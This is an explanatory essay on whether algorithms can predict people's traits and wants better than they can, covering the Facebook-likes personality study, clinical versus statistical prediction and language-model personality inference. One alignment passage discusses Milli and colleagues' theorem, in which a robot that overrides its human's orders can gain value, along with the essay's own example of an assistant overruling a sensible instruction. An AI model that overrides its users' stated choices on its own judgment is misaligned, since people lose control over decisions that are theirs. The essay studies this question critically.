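# Can algorithms predict what people think and want better than people can themselves?

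## The claim and how it can be tested

Computer models can use data about a person to predict how that person will answer a question, rate a film or act. Over the past decade or so, technologists, journalists and critics have made the stronger claim that an algorithm can know what people think and want better than they do themselves. *Better than they know themselves?* (Razinsky, 2023) collects many versions of this claim. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected Google to know its users better than their partners do, and perhaps better than they know themselves. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who sees such knowledge as a danger, has said that corporations and governments already have it.

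Some research supports the claim. In a 2015 study, a computer model that used only people's Facebook likes estimated their scores on a personality questionnaire more accurately than people who knew them did. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that only spouses came close to the model's results. More recent work uses digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person and instructed to answer as that person would.

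Razinsky separates several senses of "better": knowing a person's wishes sooner than the person does, knowing more about them, and knowing it without the usual self-serving distortions. Razinsky grants that algorithms may well do better in these ways, but argues that they could still not know people better, because self-understanding is a different kind of thing. People live through events as happening to them, and even their failures to understand themselves are part of who they are. If that is right, a test can show whether an algorithm predicts a person's answers or choices correctly more often than the person does, but not whether it knows the person better in the full sense. The practical arguments start from the narrower claim about prediction.

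### Why the claim matters

One argument for letting people choose for themselves is that they know best what suits them. Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026) finds this argument in John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, alongside arguments from autonomy and dignity. Sunstein favours "Choice Engines", AI tools that would help people overcome missing information and their own biases while leaving the decision to them. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay critical of the idea, points out that if software can predict what a buyer will want next year better than the buyer can, the buyer's knowledge is no longer a reason to leave the buyer alone.

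A version of this problem arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI system aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. But people sometimes misstate what they want. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) imagines a valet working for an ageing billionaire who is dividing a fortune among grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photographs and claims to care only about how kind and considerate each grandnephew was. The valet knows that flattery counts too, and has to select the photographs by one standard or the other. Armstrong concludes that once a system has worked out what someone truly values, corrigibility (roughly, being helpful while keeping the user in control) "adds little to the mix". Christiano replied by pointing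 to a different sort of wish, that an assistant should not change one's values without one's knowledge. An assistant that does what the user wants has to respect that wish as well.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) turns the underlying idea into a theorem. In its model, a human gives orders and a robot decides whether to carry them out. The human values each action according to a fixed set of weights, θ, on the action's features, and the robot does not know θ at the start. The human also makes mistakes, so the probability of ordering an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value to the human and β sets the amount of error. When β is near zero, the human almost always orders the best action, and as β grows, the orders become random. The robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest value under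 that estimate.

Milli and colleagues then define the autonomy advantage, Δ, as the expected value of what the robot does minus the expected value of what the human ordered. If the robot has a correct model and averages over the values of θ that the evidence leaves open, Δ is never negative. The robot can always choose to obey, so picking the option with the highest expected value cannot do worse on average than obeying. It behaves identically to an obedient robot only if the human never errs. When the human is more erratic, the robot learns more slowly because the orders are weaker evidence of θ, but it gains more in the end.

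The theorem's result depends on the robot having a correct model. In simulations where the model left out features that the human cared about, Δ could turn negative, meaning the robot would have done better to obey. For example, an assistant that ranks flats only by rent and commuting time could overrule a sensible instruction to choose one near a sick parent. The theorem also credits the human with more self-knowledge than the popular claim does. Milli and colleagues assume that the human always knows θ and errs only in giving orders, so their robot can do better than by following orders, but it never knows more than the human about what the human values.

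Related models, called assistance games, start from similar assumptions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the standard ones: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. These models therefore assume that the preferences exist from the outset and that behaviour is evidence of them. Anyone who relies on these two assumptions outside a mathematical model has to show that they hold.

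In general form, the argument is that an assistant which always follows the user's stated view loses something by the user's own lights. It has three premises:

1. The model predicts better than the person's own statement does.
2. What the model predicts is what the person wants, and not merely what the person will do.
3. There is a fact about what the person wants.

The argument can fail at any of these points. A model may be less accurate than the person. It may also correctly predict that a smoker will buy cigarettes tomorrow when the smoker wants to quit, and getting the purchase right is not evidence that the model can predict what the smoker wants. Or the person may not yet have a view for the model to get right. Someone who has never thought about where to be buried may form a view only when a relative asks, and might have formed a different one if the relative had worded the question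 differently.

The sections below test these premises. Evidence about accuracy cannot settle the separate moral question of whether better prediction would justify overriding a person. For example, someone who can always predict their spouse's vote still has no right to cast it. Alongside the argument from knowledge, Sunstein presents arguments from autonomy and dignity, which do not depend on who predicts best. The Cosmos Institute similarly objects that Choice Engines are paternalistic if they steer people towards choices they would not otherwise have made, even if people remain free to refuse.

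### Targets and comparators

A predictor is whatever makes the prediction, which may be a formula, a trained model, a friend or the person the prediction is about. The target is what it predicts, which may be a personality trait score, a survey answer, a choice, a rating or a want. Researchers can check predictions of the first four against a record, but they have to infer a want from one of the others because it leaves no record of its own.

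The comparator is whom or what the predictor has to beat. Reports that a model has outdone "people" may refer to any of three:

- other people, such as friends, spouses, colleagues or strangers;
- the person's own forecast of what they will do or answer;
- the person's own repeated answer, that is, how often people say the same thing when someone puts the same question to them again later (test-retest agreement).

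The most direct way to test whether a model predicts better than a person's own statement is to compare its prediction with that person's forecast. A model that predicts better than the person's friend may still do worse than the person. Asking people the same question more than once shows how stable their answers are, and so how accurate we can reasonably expect any predictor to be.

What an algorithm predicts limits whom it can be compared with. The 2015 personality study measured accuracy against the participants' own questionnaire scores, so it could test whether the computer was more accurate than their friends and relatives, but could not meaningfully test whether it was more accurate than the participants themselves.

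How hard the human comparator is to beat also depends on what is being predicted. The psychologist Simine Vazire, in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), proposes that people judge their own inner states, such as anxiety and optimism, better than others can, while others who know them well are better judges of their overt behaviour, such as how funny or assertive they are. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, similarly argues that people have privileged access to their private doubts and ambivalence but no such advantage in predicting their own public acts. A model that judges a person's anxiety better than friends do has therefore outperformed them on a trait they are relatively poor at judging.

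### Measures of accuracy

Suppose an employer offers an extra weekend shift to 100 workers, and 60 say yes. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, so predicting yes for everyone gives 60% accuracy without using any information about individual workers. The accuracy reached by predicting the group's most common answer for everyone is called the modal-answer baseline. To test whether an algorithm can predict what individuals will do, we must compare its accuracy with this baseline, not with zero.

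Real surveys have high baselines too. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Random guessing got 35% of the answers right, and giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question got 59.3%. A model with 65% accuracy on those questions would have been less than six points better than predicting the same answers for everyone.

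Accuracy alone can understate or overstate how well a predictor distinguishes between individuals. The table compares three imaginary predictors on the 100 workers. Its last column gives the correlation between predictions and answers across people, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they follow a rising straight line exactly.

| Predictor | Correct out of 100 | Predicted yes rate minus actual rate | Correlation across people |
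|---|---|---|---|
| Yes for everyone | 60 | +40 points | None, since the predictions never vary |
| Yes for 60 workers, 45 of them rightly | 70 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Yes for 20 workers, 19 of them rightly | 58 | −40 points | 0.36 |

The cautious predictor that predicts yes for only 20 workers scores below the baseline, even though 19 of those 20 do say yes. It has a large bias, which is the gap between the average prediction and the average outcome. But it also has real discrimination, which is how well predictions separate people who will act in a certain way from those who will not. A forecaster who gives every worker a 60% chance of saying yes, which is the base rate (the share of the group that says yes), has no bias and no discrimination.

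The difference between bias and correlation matters when people forecast their own behaviour. Dunning describes a study in which 90% of eligible students said they would vote in a coming election. Other students, who had a little information about them, predicted that 67% would. Only 61% voted, so the self-forecasts were 29 points too high and the peers' forecasts six points too high. But in one of the voting studies, self-predictions correlated with actual voting about as strongly as peers' predictions did (0.51 and 0.48). A model could easily be less biased than such self-forecasts without being any better at identifying which people will vote.

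Many targets are points on a scale, where near misses deserve some credit. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) divides the average distance between prediction and answer by the length of the scale, then subtracts the result from 1 to get accuracy. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The measure is lenient, since random answers scored 0.629 across the paper's outcomes, and a predictor that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75 if people's true answers were spread evenly along the scale.

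Correlation across people on one question shows whether a model predicts higher answers for the people who gave higher answers, which this kind of accuracy can miss. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that uses only demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model with more personal data might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second model's predictions show who feels less in control. The result was similar for one of their real outcomes, where personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Correlation is the useful figure for deciding which of two people is more likely to buy a product, but someone who wants an assistant to act on their actual answer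 needs the prediction to be close to it.

Correlation across questions for one person measures what Jaksic and Schlegel (2020), in *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities*, call profile accuracy. Trait accuracy, by contrast, compares people on a single trait. A judge with high profile accuracy can tell whether someone is more agreeable than extraverted. But people's profiles are similar, so a predictor can score well without telling people apart. Suppose it rates everybody 6 for kindness, 5 for punctuality and 3 for anxiety. If one person's own ratings are 7, 5 and 2, and another's are 5, 4 and 3, the predictor's ratings correlate above 0.98 with both. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier study of digital twins, which reported much higher correlations than theirs, had computed them across questions.

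Individuation is how far a prediction reflects a particular person rather than people at large, or people of the same age, sex and politics. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* illustrates the problem with Paige, who forms an accurate impression of Tyler. Paige may have picked up cues from Tyler, or may just know what most people are like. Psychologists separate the two by statistically removing the average person's profile, and they call what is left distinctive accuracy. Researchers can test a language model more directly by changing the information it receives. Peng and colleagues gave a model no personal information, then 14 demographic facts, then a person's answers to more than 500 questions. Any improvement from the demographic version to the full one reflects the individual rather than the demographic group.

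Even with a well-chosen measure, the result depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose colleagues guess 65 of the 100 workers' answers correctly, the workers themselves predict 75 correctly a month ahead, and 80 workers give the same answer when the employer repeats the offer. A model with 70 correct predictions beats the colleagues by five points and reaches 87.5% of the workers' own consistency. Either figure could make the model look impressive, even though it predicts five fewer answers correctly than the workers do.

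## Why a formula fitted to a person's judgments can outperform the person

Decades before digital twins, psychologists found that a simple formula fitted to an expert's judgments could be more accurate than the expert. This seems paradoxical, because the weight the formula gives each piece of evidence is derived only from those judgments. The finding came out of a longer dispute over whether experts should combine evidence in their heads or use a formula.

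### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a person looks over the evidence and forms an overall judgment, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines the evidence, usually with weights taken from past cases with known outcomes. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two and concluded that the formulas generally did at least as well as the people. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%. The two were about equally accurate in the rest.

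*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives an example from graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. A formula based on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college correlated 0.38 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated only 0.19 with those faculty ratings, although that figure is based on just 23 students.

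Dawes's explanation is that people are good at picking out relevant evidence but poor at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features of each slide, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. A formula that combined the recorded features predicted how long the patients survived, but the doctors' overall ratings did not.

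### Copying the clinician

The formulas described so far were fitted to actual outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked what could be done when outcomes are not available. For example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre rarely finds out what happened to each caller, so researchers have little to fit a formula to except the psychologist's own judgments.

To test whether such a formula would help, Goldberg used a task with known outcomes. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Psychologists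 call a formula fitted this way a bootstrapping model.

Of the 29 formulas, 25 matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists whose judgments they were fitted to. The gain was small, with an average correlation with the diagnoses of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the remaining patients, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons. The best possible weighted sum, fitted directly to the diagnoses, had a correlation of 0.46.

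Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. This average reached 0.35, and a formula fitted to it did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled out much of the individual psychologists' inconsistency, which left the formula little to correct.

### The lens model equation

Psychologists explain these results with the lens model equation. It compares two weighted sums of the same evidence, one that predicts the outcome as well as possible and one that predicts the judge's ratings as well as possible:

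r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome.
- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the formula for the outcome. It shows how predictable the outcome is from this evidence.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula for the judge. It shows how consistently the judge follows a single set of weights.
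- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the judge weighs the evidence in roughly the way that best predicts the outcome.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas miss. It is positive when the judge has useful information that the formulas lack, or combines the evidence in a useful way that a weighted sum cannot express.

If the formula fitted to the judge's judgments replaces the judge, its predictions follow its weights exactly. Rs then becomes 1, the second half of the equation becomes zero, and accuracy is G·Re.

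A judge with G = 0.9, Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0 has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38, while the formula's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The formula uses the judge's own weights but applies them the same way every time, whereas a tired or distracted judge may rate the same profile differently on different days. To match the formula, this judge would need a C of about 0.28.

Rs can also fall below 1 because a judge follows a consistent rule that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. A clinician might, for example, treat a high score on one scale as alarming only when another score is low. The formula drops such rules along with the random errors, so it does better than the clinician only if the accuracy gained by removing the errors exceeds any lost with the rules. In Goldberg's study, perfect consistency added about 0.07 to the average psychologist's accuracy, and losing what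 the formula could not capture reduced it by about 0.05, which explains the small net gain.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) applied the equation to 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The average accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the formulas fitted to them. The second figure is the product of G and Re, not the result of testing the formulas on new cases, so it may be somewhat too high. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, many with only two or three pieces of evidence. The 2008 journal version covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

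### How much of the judge the formula copies

If a formula succeeds because it applies the judge's own weights without error, other weights should do worse. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested this with formulas whose weights were random except in direction, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tested formulas that weighted every piece of evidence equally. The table shows the correlation with the outcome in five studies that Dawes reports.

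| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
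| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

On average, random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better than either in every study. This is because weighted sums of the same evidence tend to agree as long as each piece of evidence counts in the right direction. Even if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

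The random formulas are also perfectly consistent, so these results fit the idea that removing noise improves accuracy. But they weaken the idea that the formula succeeds by capturing how a particular judge thinks. Goldberg's formulas could have beaten the psychologists while reflecting little more than the direction in which each score pointed, and most of the psychologists presumably agreed on that. A formula can therefore outperform a person without being tailored much to them, so its accuracy alone is poor evidence that it has learned what is distinctive about them.

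### The broken-leg case

Meehl gave a well-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. The equation has no term for broken legs, so someone who knows about the accident can easily make a better prediction.

Knowledge of this kind raises C in the lens model equation. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of only 0.05, but it was higher where judges had more chance to use what they knew. It averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the evidence themselves, compared with 0.03 when researchers gave it to them. Experts averaged 0.17 and novices 0.03. Putting the experts' average figures into the equation suggests that their extra knowledge raised their accuracy by about 0.06, while inconsistency lowered it by about 0.09.

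That would leave formulas only a small advantage over experts, and a later meta-analysis also found a small one. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn as they went, because people making real decisions rarely get such help. Formulas fitted to the judges were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the 52 remaining tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the data are consistent with no advantage over them.

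Many of the comparisons also give people little chance to use unusual facts that the formula lacks. Dawes reports finding no study in which clinical judgment beat statistical prediction, but his claim covers only studies where both used the same codable information. People forecasting their own behaviour, by contrast, may know about this morning's argument or tomorrow's hospital appointment, while a model trained on their past behaviour may have no record of either.

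However, people can also see exceptions where there are none. A broken leg makes a trip to the cinema very unlikely, but most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who did better. Experience may not correct such overconfidence, because a prediction can make itself come true. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them less attentively and then gets a small tip.

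### The need for an outside standard

Goldberg's formulas could outperform the psychologists whose ratings they were fitted to because both were scored against hospital diagnoses. If the formulas had been scored against the psychologists' own ratings, every difference between formula and psychologist would have counted as the formula's error.

Recent work with language models uses a target of this second kind. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models could predict the answers of individual US Supreme Court justices. They first had language models score a justice's past opinions on 14 aspects of legal philosophy, such as whether the justice leaned towards natural law or legal positivism, and averaged the scores to form a profile. The ten models then received the facts of a new case, a yes-or-no legal question and the profile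 without the justice's name, and predicted the justice's answer.

The test used 110 cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent that gave opposite answers. Without a profile, a model could not tell the two justices apart, so its accuracy was 50% by design. With the profiles, average accuracy rose to 61.7%, and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%, so the profiles carried some information about the individual justice. But the models were right about only 41% of the dissents, compared with 83% of the majority opinions. Even without a profile, they gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, possibly because many of these decisions were in their training data.

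The test used people's own answers as the standard, as the 2015 personality study did, so it could not show that a model was a better judge than the justice. The same limit applies to personalised reward models, which score AI answers by how much one user is expected to like them.

Kaufmann and Wittmann separately analyzed tasks where accuracy was measured against someone else's judgment, such as a physician's or a faculty's. The formulas' average gain on those tasks was 0.03, compared with 0.08 on tasks where accuracy was measured against an objective fact. Only four tasks used a judgment as the standard, too few to show a real difference. None of the four tested whether the formula came closer to what the judge would have concluded after more thought.

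A teacher who gives the same essay a B on Monday and a C on Friday would probably agree that one of the marks is a mistake, and might welcome a formula that applied the teacher's own standards consistently. But people do not always want to be consistent. Someone who likes curry slightly more than pasta may still want pasta on some evenings, and a formula that recommended curry every night would treat this wish for variety as error.

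To tell which kind of case they have, researchers would need a separate record of what people think on reflection. They could ask the same question again later, or show people the formula's answer beside their own and ask which one they stand by. With the second method, some people might choose the formula's answer only because they trust a computer more than themselves.

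## Personality: computer models against friends, family and spouses

Personality has no equivalent of the hospital diagnoses that Goldberg used, so researchers who study how well people judge one another usually give the person being judged a questionnaire and treat the answers as correct. Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness (roughly, curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood).

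### The Facebook study

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used this standard to compare a computer with people's friends. Its data came from 86,220 volunteers who took a 100-item Big Five questionnaire through a Facebook app called myPersonality and let the app see their likes. For each trait, the researchers fitted a linear regression, which adds up a weight for every page a person has liked. Liking Salvador Dalí or meditation, for example, raised a person's predicted openness. With so many pages, some will go with a trait by coincidence, so the researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of uninformative likes to zero. They tested the model on volunteers whose scores they had not used to fit it.

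Volunteers could also invite Facebook friends and relatives to rate them on a 10-item questionnaire. The researchers had one rating for 17,622 volunteers and two for 14,410. Averaged over the five traits, the model's estimates correlated 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings. Suppose we pick two volunteers at random and ask which one scored higher on extraversion. If scores follow a bell curve, a predictor with a correlation of 0.56 gets this right about 69% of the time, compared with about 66% for a correlation of 0.49 and 50% for a coin toss.

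The model became more accurate with more likes. *Facebook's Infection*, a University of Cambridge press release about the study, reported that the model needed 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or housemate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 likes, and with that many the model's accuracy was 0.56. Spouses' accuracy was 0.58, but the difference was not statistically significant.

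However, Youyou et al. took the figures for colleagues, relatives and spouses from a meta-analysis of earlier research, in which other judges had rated other people. Only the overall figure of 0.49 comes from people who knew the volunteers, so the study never compared the model with a husband or wife judging the same person.

The researchers also compared agreement between models with agreement between friends. They split each volunteer's likes at random and fitted a separate model to each half. The two models' estimates had a correlation of 0.62, while two friends' ratings of the same volunteer had a correlation of 0.38. The lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean the friends judged poorly, because a colleague and a sister see different sides of someone, while two random halves of one list of likes are probably similar.

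### How large the model's lead was

The correlations of 0.56 and 0.49 both include a correction for measurement error. Questionnaire answers are partly random, which pulls correlations towards zero, and researchers can estimate what the correlation would be without this noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. Youyou and colleagues estimated it from how closely people's answers to the questions on each trait agreed. They assumed that the model's estimates had no noise, so correcting for noise in the judgments raised only the friends' figure.

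This correction matters because the friends answered only two questions per trait, while the volunteers answered 20. For a similar 10-item questionnaire, *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* gives expected reliabilities of 0.38 to 0.72 when researchers measure agreement between the two questions, but 0.79 to 0.90 when they measure how similarly people answer on two occasions. If the friends' ratings had a raw correlation of 0.35 with the volunteers' scores, correcting for a reliability of 0.55 would raise it to 0.47, while correcting for a reliability of 0.85 would raise it only to 0.38, leaving aside noise in the volunteers' scores. The choice of reliability could therefore change the friends' figure by more than the 0.07 gap between them and the model.

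It is unclear whom the short questionnaire favoured overall. Agreement between two questions may understate the friends' reliability, in which case the correction made them look more accurate than they were. But no correction can account for what the friends knew that the two questions didn't cover. According to the Cambridge release, the friends were about as accurate as the judges in earlier research, so the short form probably did not distort the result badly.

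The model also applied the same weights to everyone. Each friend usually rated one volunteer, so a generous friend and a strict one might give different ratings to equally outgoing people. The model had learned from tens of thousands of completed questionnaires how likes relate to answers, and the friends had no such training. Kosinski's own explanation is that computers can use far more information, while people give too much weight to one or two examples. This is close to Dawes's view that people are poor at combining evidence.

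The model left most of the differences between people unexplained. Its correlation of 0.56 means it accounted for about 31% of the variation in the volunteers' scores (0.56 squared is 0.31), and its typical error would be only about 17% smaller than if it gave everyone the average score. The volunteers were also an unusual group. They had all chosen to take a personality test on Facebook, and those with outside ratings had invited their own judges. The model could infer little about someone who rarely liked anything on Facebook, and Youyou and colleagues accepted that people might remain better judges of traits that leave no digital record.

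### Tests on life outcomes

The study also tested whether the model could do better than the volunteers themselves, which the main comparison could not show because the volunteers' own answers were the standard. The researchers used three sets of trait scores, from the volunteers, their friends and the model, to predict 13 outcomes and characteristics, including life satisfaction, depression, political attitudes, physical health and substance use.

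The model's trait scores predicted all of the 13 except life satisfaction better than the friends' ratings did. The model's scores also did better than the volunteers' self-ratings on four: substance use, field of study, activity on Facebook and the size of the person's social network there. The self-ratings did about as well or better on the other nine.

Two of the four wins concern behaviour on Facebook, where a model built from Facebook data has an obvious advantage. Field of study also favours the model, because a nursing student may like several pages about nursing, and those likes can make the model's trait estimates reflect the subject as well as the student's character. The win on substance use is more impressive. As Youyou and colleagues point out, most of the outcomes were also self-reported, which should have helped the self-ratings.

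But these tests compared the model with five trait scores from a personality questionnaire, not with what the volunteers knew about the outcomes. People know what they study and whether they smoke, and the researchers got the right answers for most of the outcomes by asking them. The results show that likes can carry information about a few parts of someone's life that a personality questionnaire misses, but not that the model could predict those parts better than the person could.

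When the model and the person disagree about a trait, the disagreement can also be attributed to the person. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* (Bailey, Matz and colleagues, 2020) compared likes-based estimates for 9,237 Facebook users with their self-ratings, and treated the gap as a sign of how much each user idealised themselves online. Users with smaller gaps reported slightly higher life satisfaction, although the gap explained only about 1% of the differences in satisfaction. This interpretation assumes that people whose likes do not fit their self-image are trying to look better than they are. Since the model leaves so much unexplained, many of the gaps could be its errors.

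### Which traits people know best

Vazire has tested who is right when a person and an outside judge disagree, using measures that depend on neither. In Vazire's self-other knowledge asymmetry model, who judges a trait more accurately depends on whether it concerns inner states or overt behaviour, and on how evaluative it is, meaning how desirable or undesirable people consider it. People have a lot at stake in whether they are intelligent or creative, so Vazire predicts that their friends judge these traits more accurately than they do themselves.

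To test this, Vazire (2010, *Who Knows What About a Person?*) had 165 participants rate themselves and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. Vazire then measured the traits in the laboratory. In the anxiety test, described in the essay for the National Humanities Center, participants gave a stern-looking experimenter a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders later watched the videos for nervous hand and mouth movements.

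Participants rated their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, while the friends were more accurate about the participants' intelligence and creativity. Their accuracy did not differ for assertiveness and talkativeness, so the friends' better view of overt behaviour gave them no measurable advantage on those traits.

Friends and relatives usually rated participants' intelligence and creativity higher than the participants did themselves, so vanity does not explain the result for these traits. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire wrote that some people overestimated themselves on such traits and others underestimated themselves, so self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. Friends were too generous to nearly everyone but still gave the highest ratings to the most able people.

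In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) compared ratings of people's everyday behaviour with recordings of it. For four days, participants carried a recorder that switched itself on at regular intervals. Self-ratings and ratings from close friends and relatives matched the recorded behaviour about equally well overall. Participants were better at judging how much they argued, while their friends and relatives were better at judging how often they went to class.

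These findings suggest that an algorithm has the best chance of judging people more accurately than they judge themselves on traits they care about being good at. A model like the one in the Facebook study is poorly suited to this because it learns to reproduce self-ratings. If people's ratings of their own creativity are nearly worthless, the model will learn to predict those ratings rather than their actual creativity. To do better, it would have to learn from test results or from ratings by people who know the person well.

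### Later studies of digital traces

A correlation of 0.56 is high for this kind of research. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that an earlier study by Kosinski and colleagues, which used Facebook Likes from more than 58,000 people, found correlations between 0.29 and 0.43. Two reviews pooled many studies: *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found averages from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits* found an average of 0.34 for Facebook data. The 2015 result is higher partly because it was corrected for measurement error, and the size of that study's training sample may explain more of the difference.

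Both reviews found that predictions improved when the models also used demographic facts such as age and sex. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from knowing what people of a certain age and sex are like, which requires knowing little about the individual. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, 2023) found only small to moderate associations between phone use and personality. Combining several kinds of phone data improved the predictions for every trait except neuroticism.

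*Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024) is the only one of the reviews that covers human judges as well as computers. It pooled 30 samples in which people judged others and 42 studies in which computers did. Human judgments correlated with self-reports at averages ranging from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness, while computer predictions averaged 0.30. Vazire's model would predict the low figure for neuroticism, since that trait consists largely of inner states.

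This is roughly the reverse of the 2015 result. It means that the model's lead in the Facebook study is not typical of the field, and that a computer with less data or a smaller training sample could easily do worse than a friend. It does not prove that people are better judges, because the humans and the computers judged different people from different material.

### Language models as judges of personality

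A language model can estimate personality without being fitted to questionnaire scores, which researchers call zero-shot use, because its training text already includes a lot about how different kinds of people talk. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, tried this with ChatGPT on people's Facebook status updates. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025) tried it with two later models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on two years of Facebook activity, and found correlations no better than those in the 2023 study.

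Speech has usually given stronger results. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on scoring the Big Five from recordings of people saying whatever came to mind and from short daily video diaries. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) used about two weeks of one-minute diaries from 108 people to rate psychological problems such as anxiety, detachment and antagonism. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a language model held a guided conversation with each participant and could ask follow-up questions. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of interviews with 518 people.

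| Study | What the models read | Correlation with self-reports | People judging the same participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | Facebook status updates | 0.29 on average | None |
| *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* | Two years of Facebook activity | 0.18 to 0.31, after correction | None |
| Wright and colleagues | Streams of thought and video diaries | As high as published benchmarks, or higher | None |
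| Ringwald and colleagues | One-minute diaries | 0.32 to 0.61 | Trainee psychologists, from clinical interviews |
| *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* | Guided conversation | 0.38 to 0.58 | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | Weak for zero-shot use, up to 0.72 after training | None |

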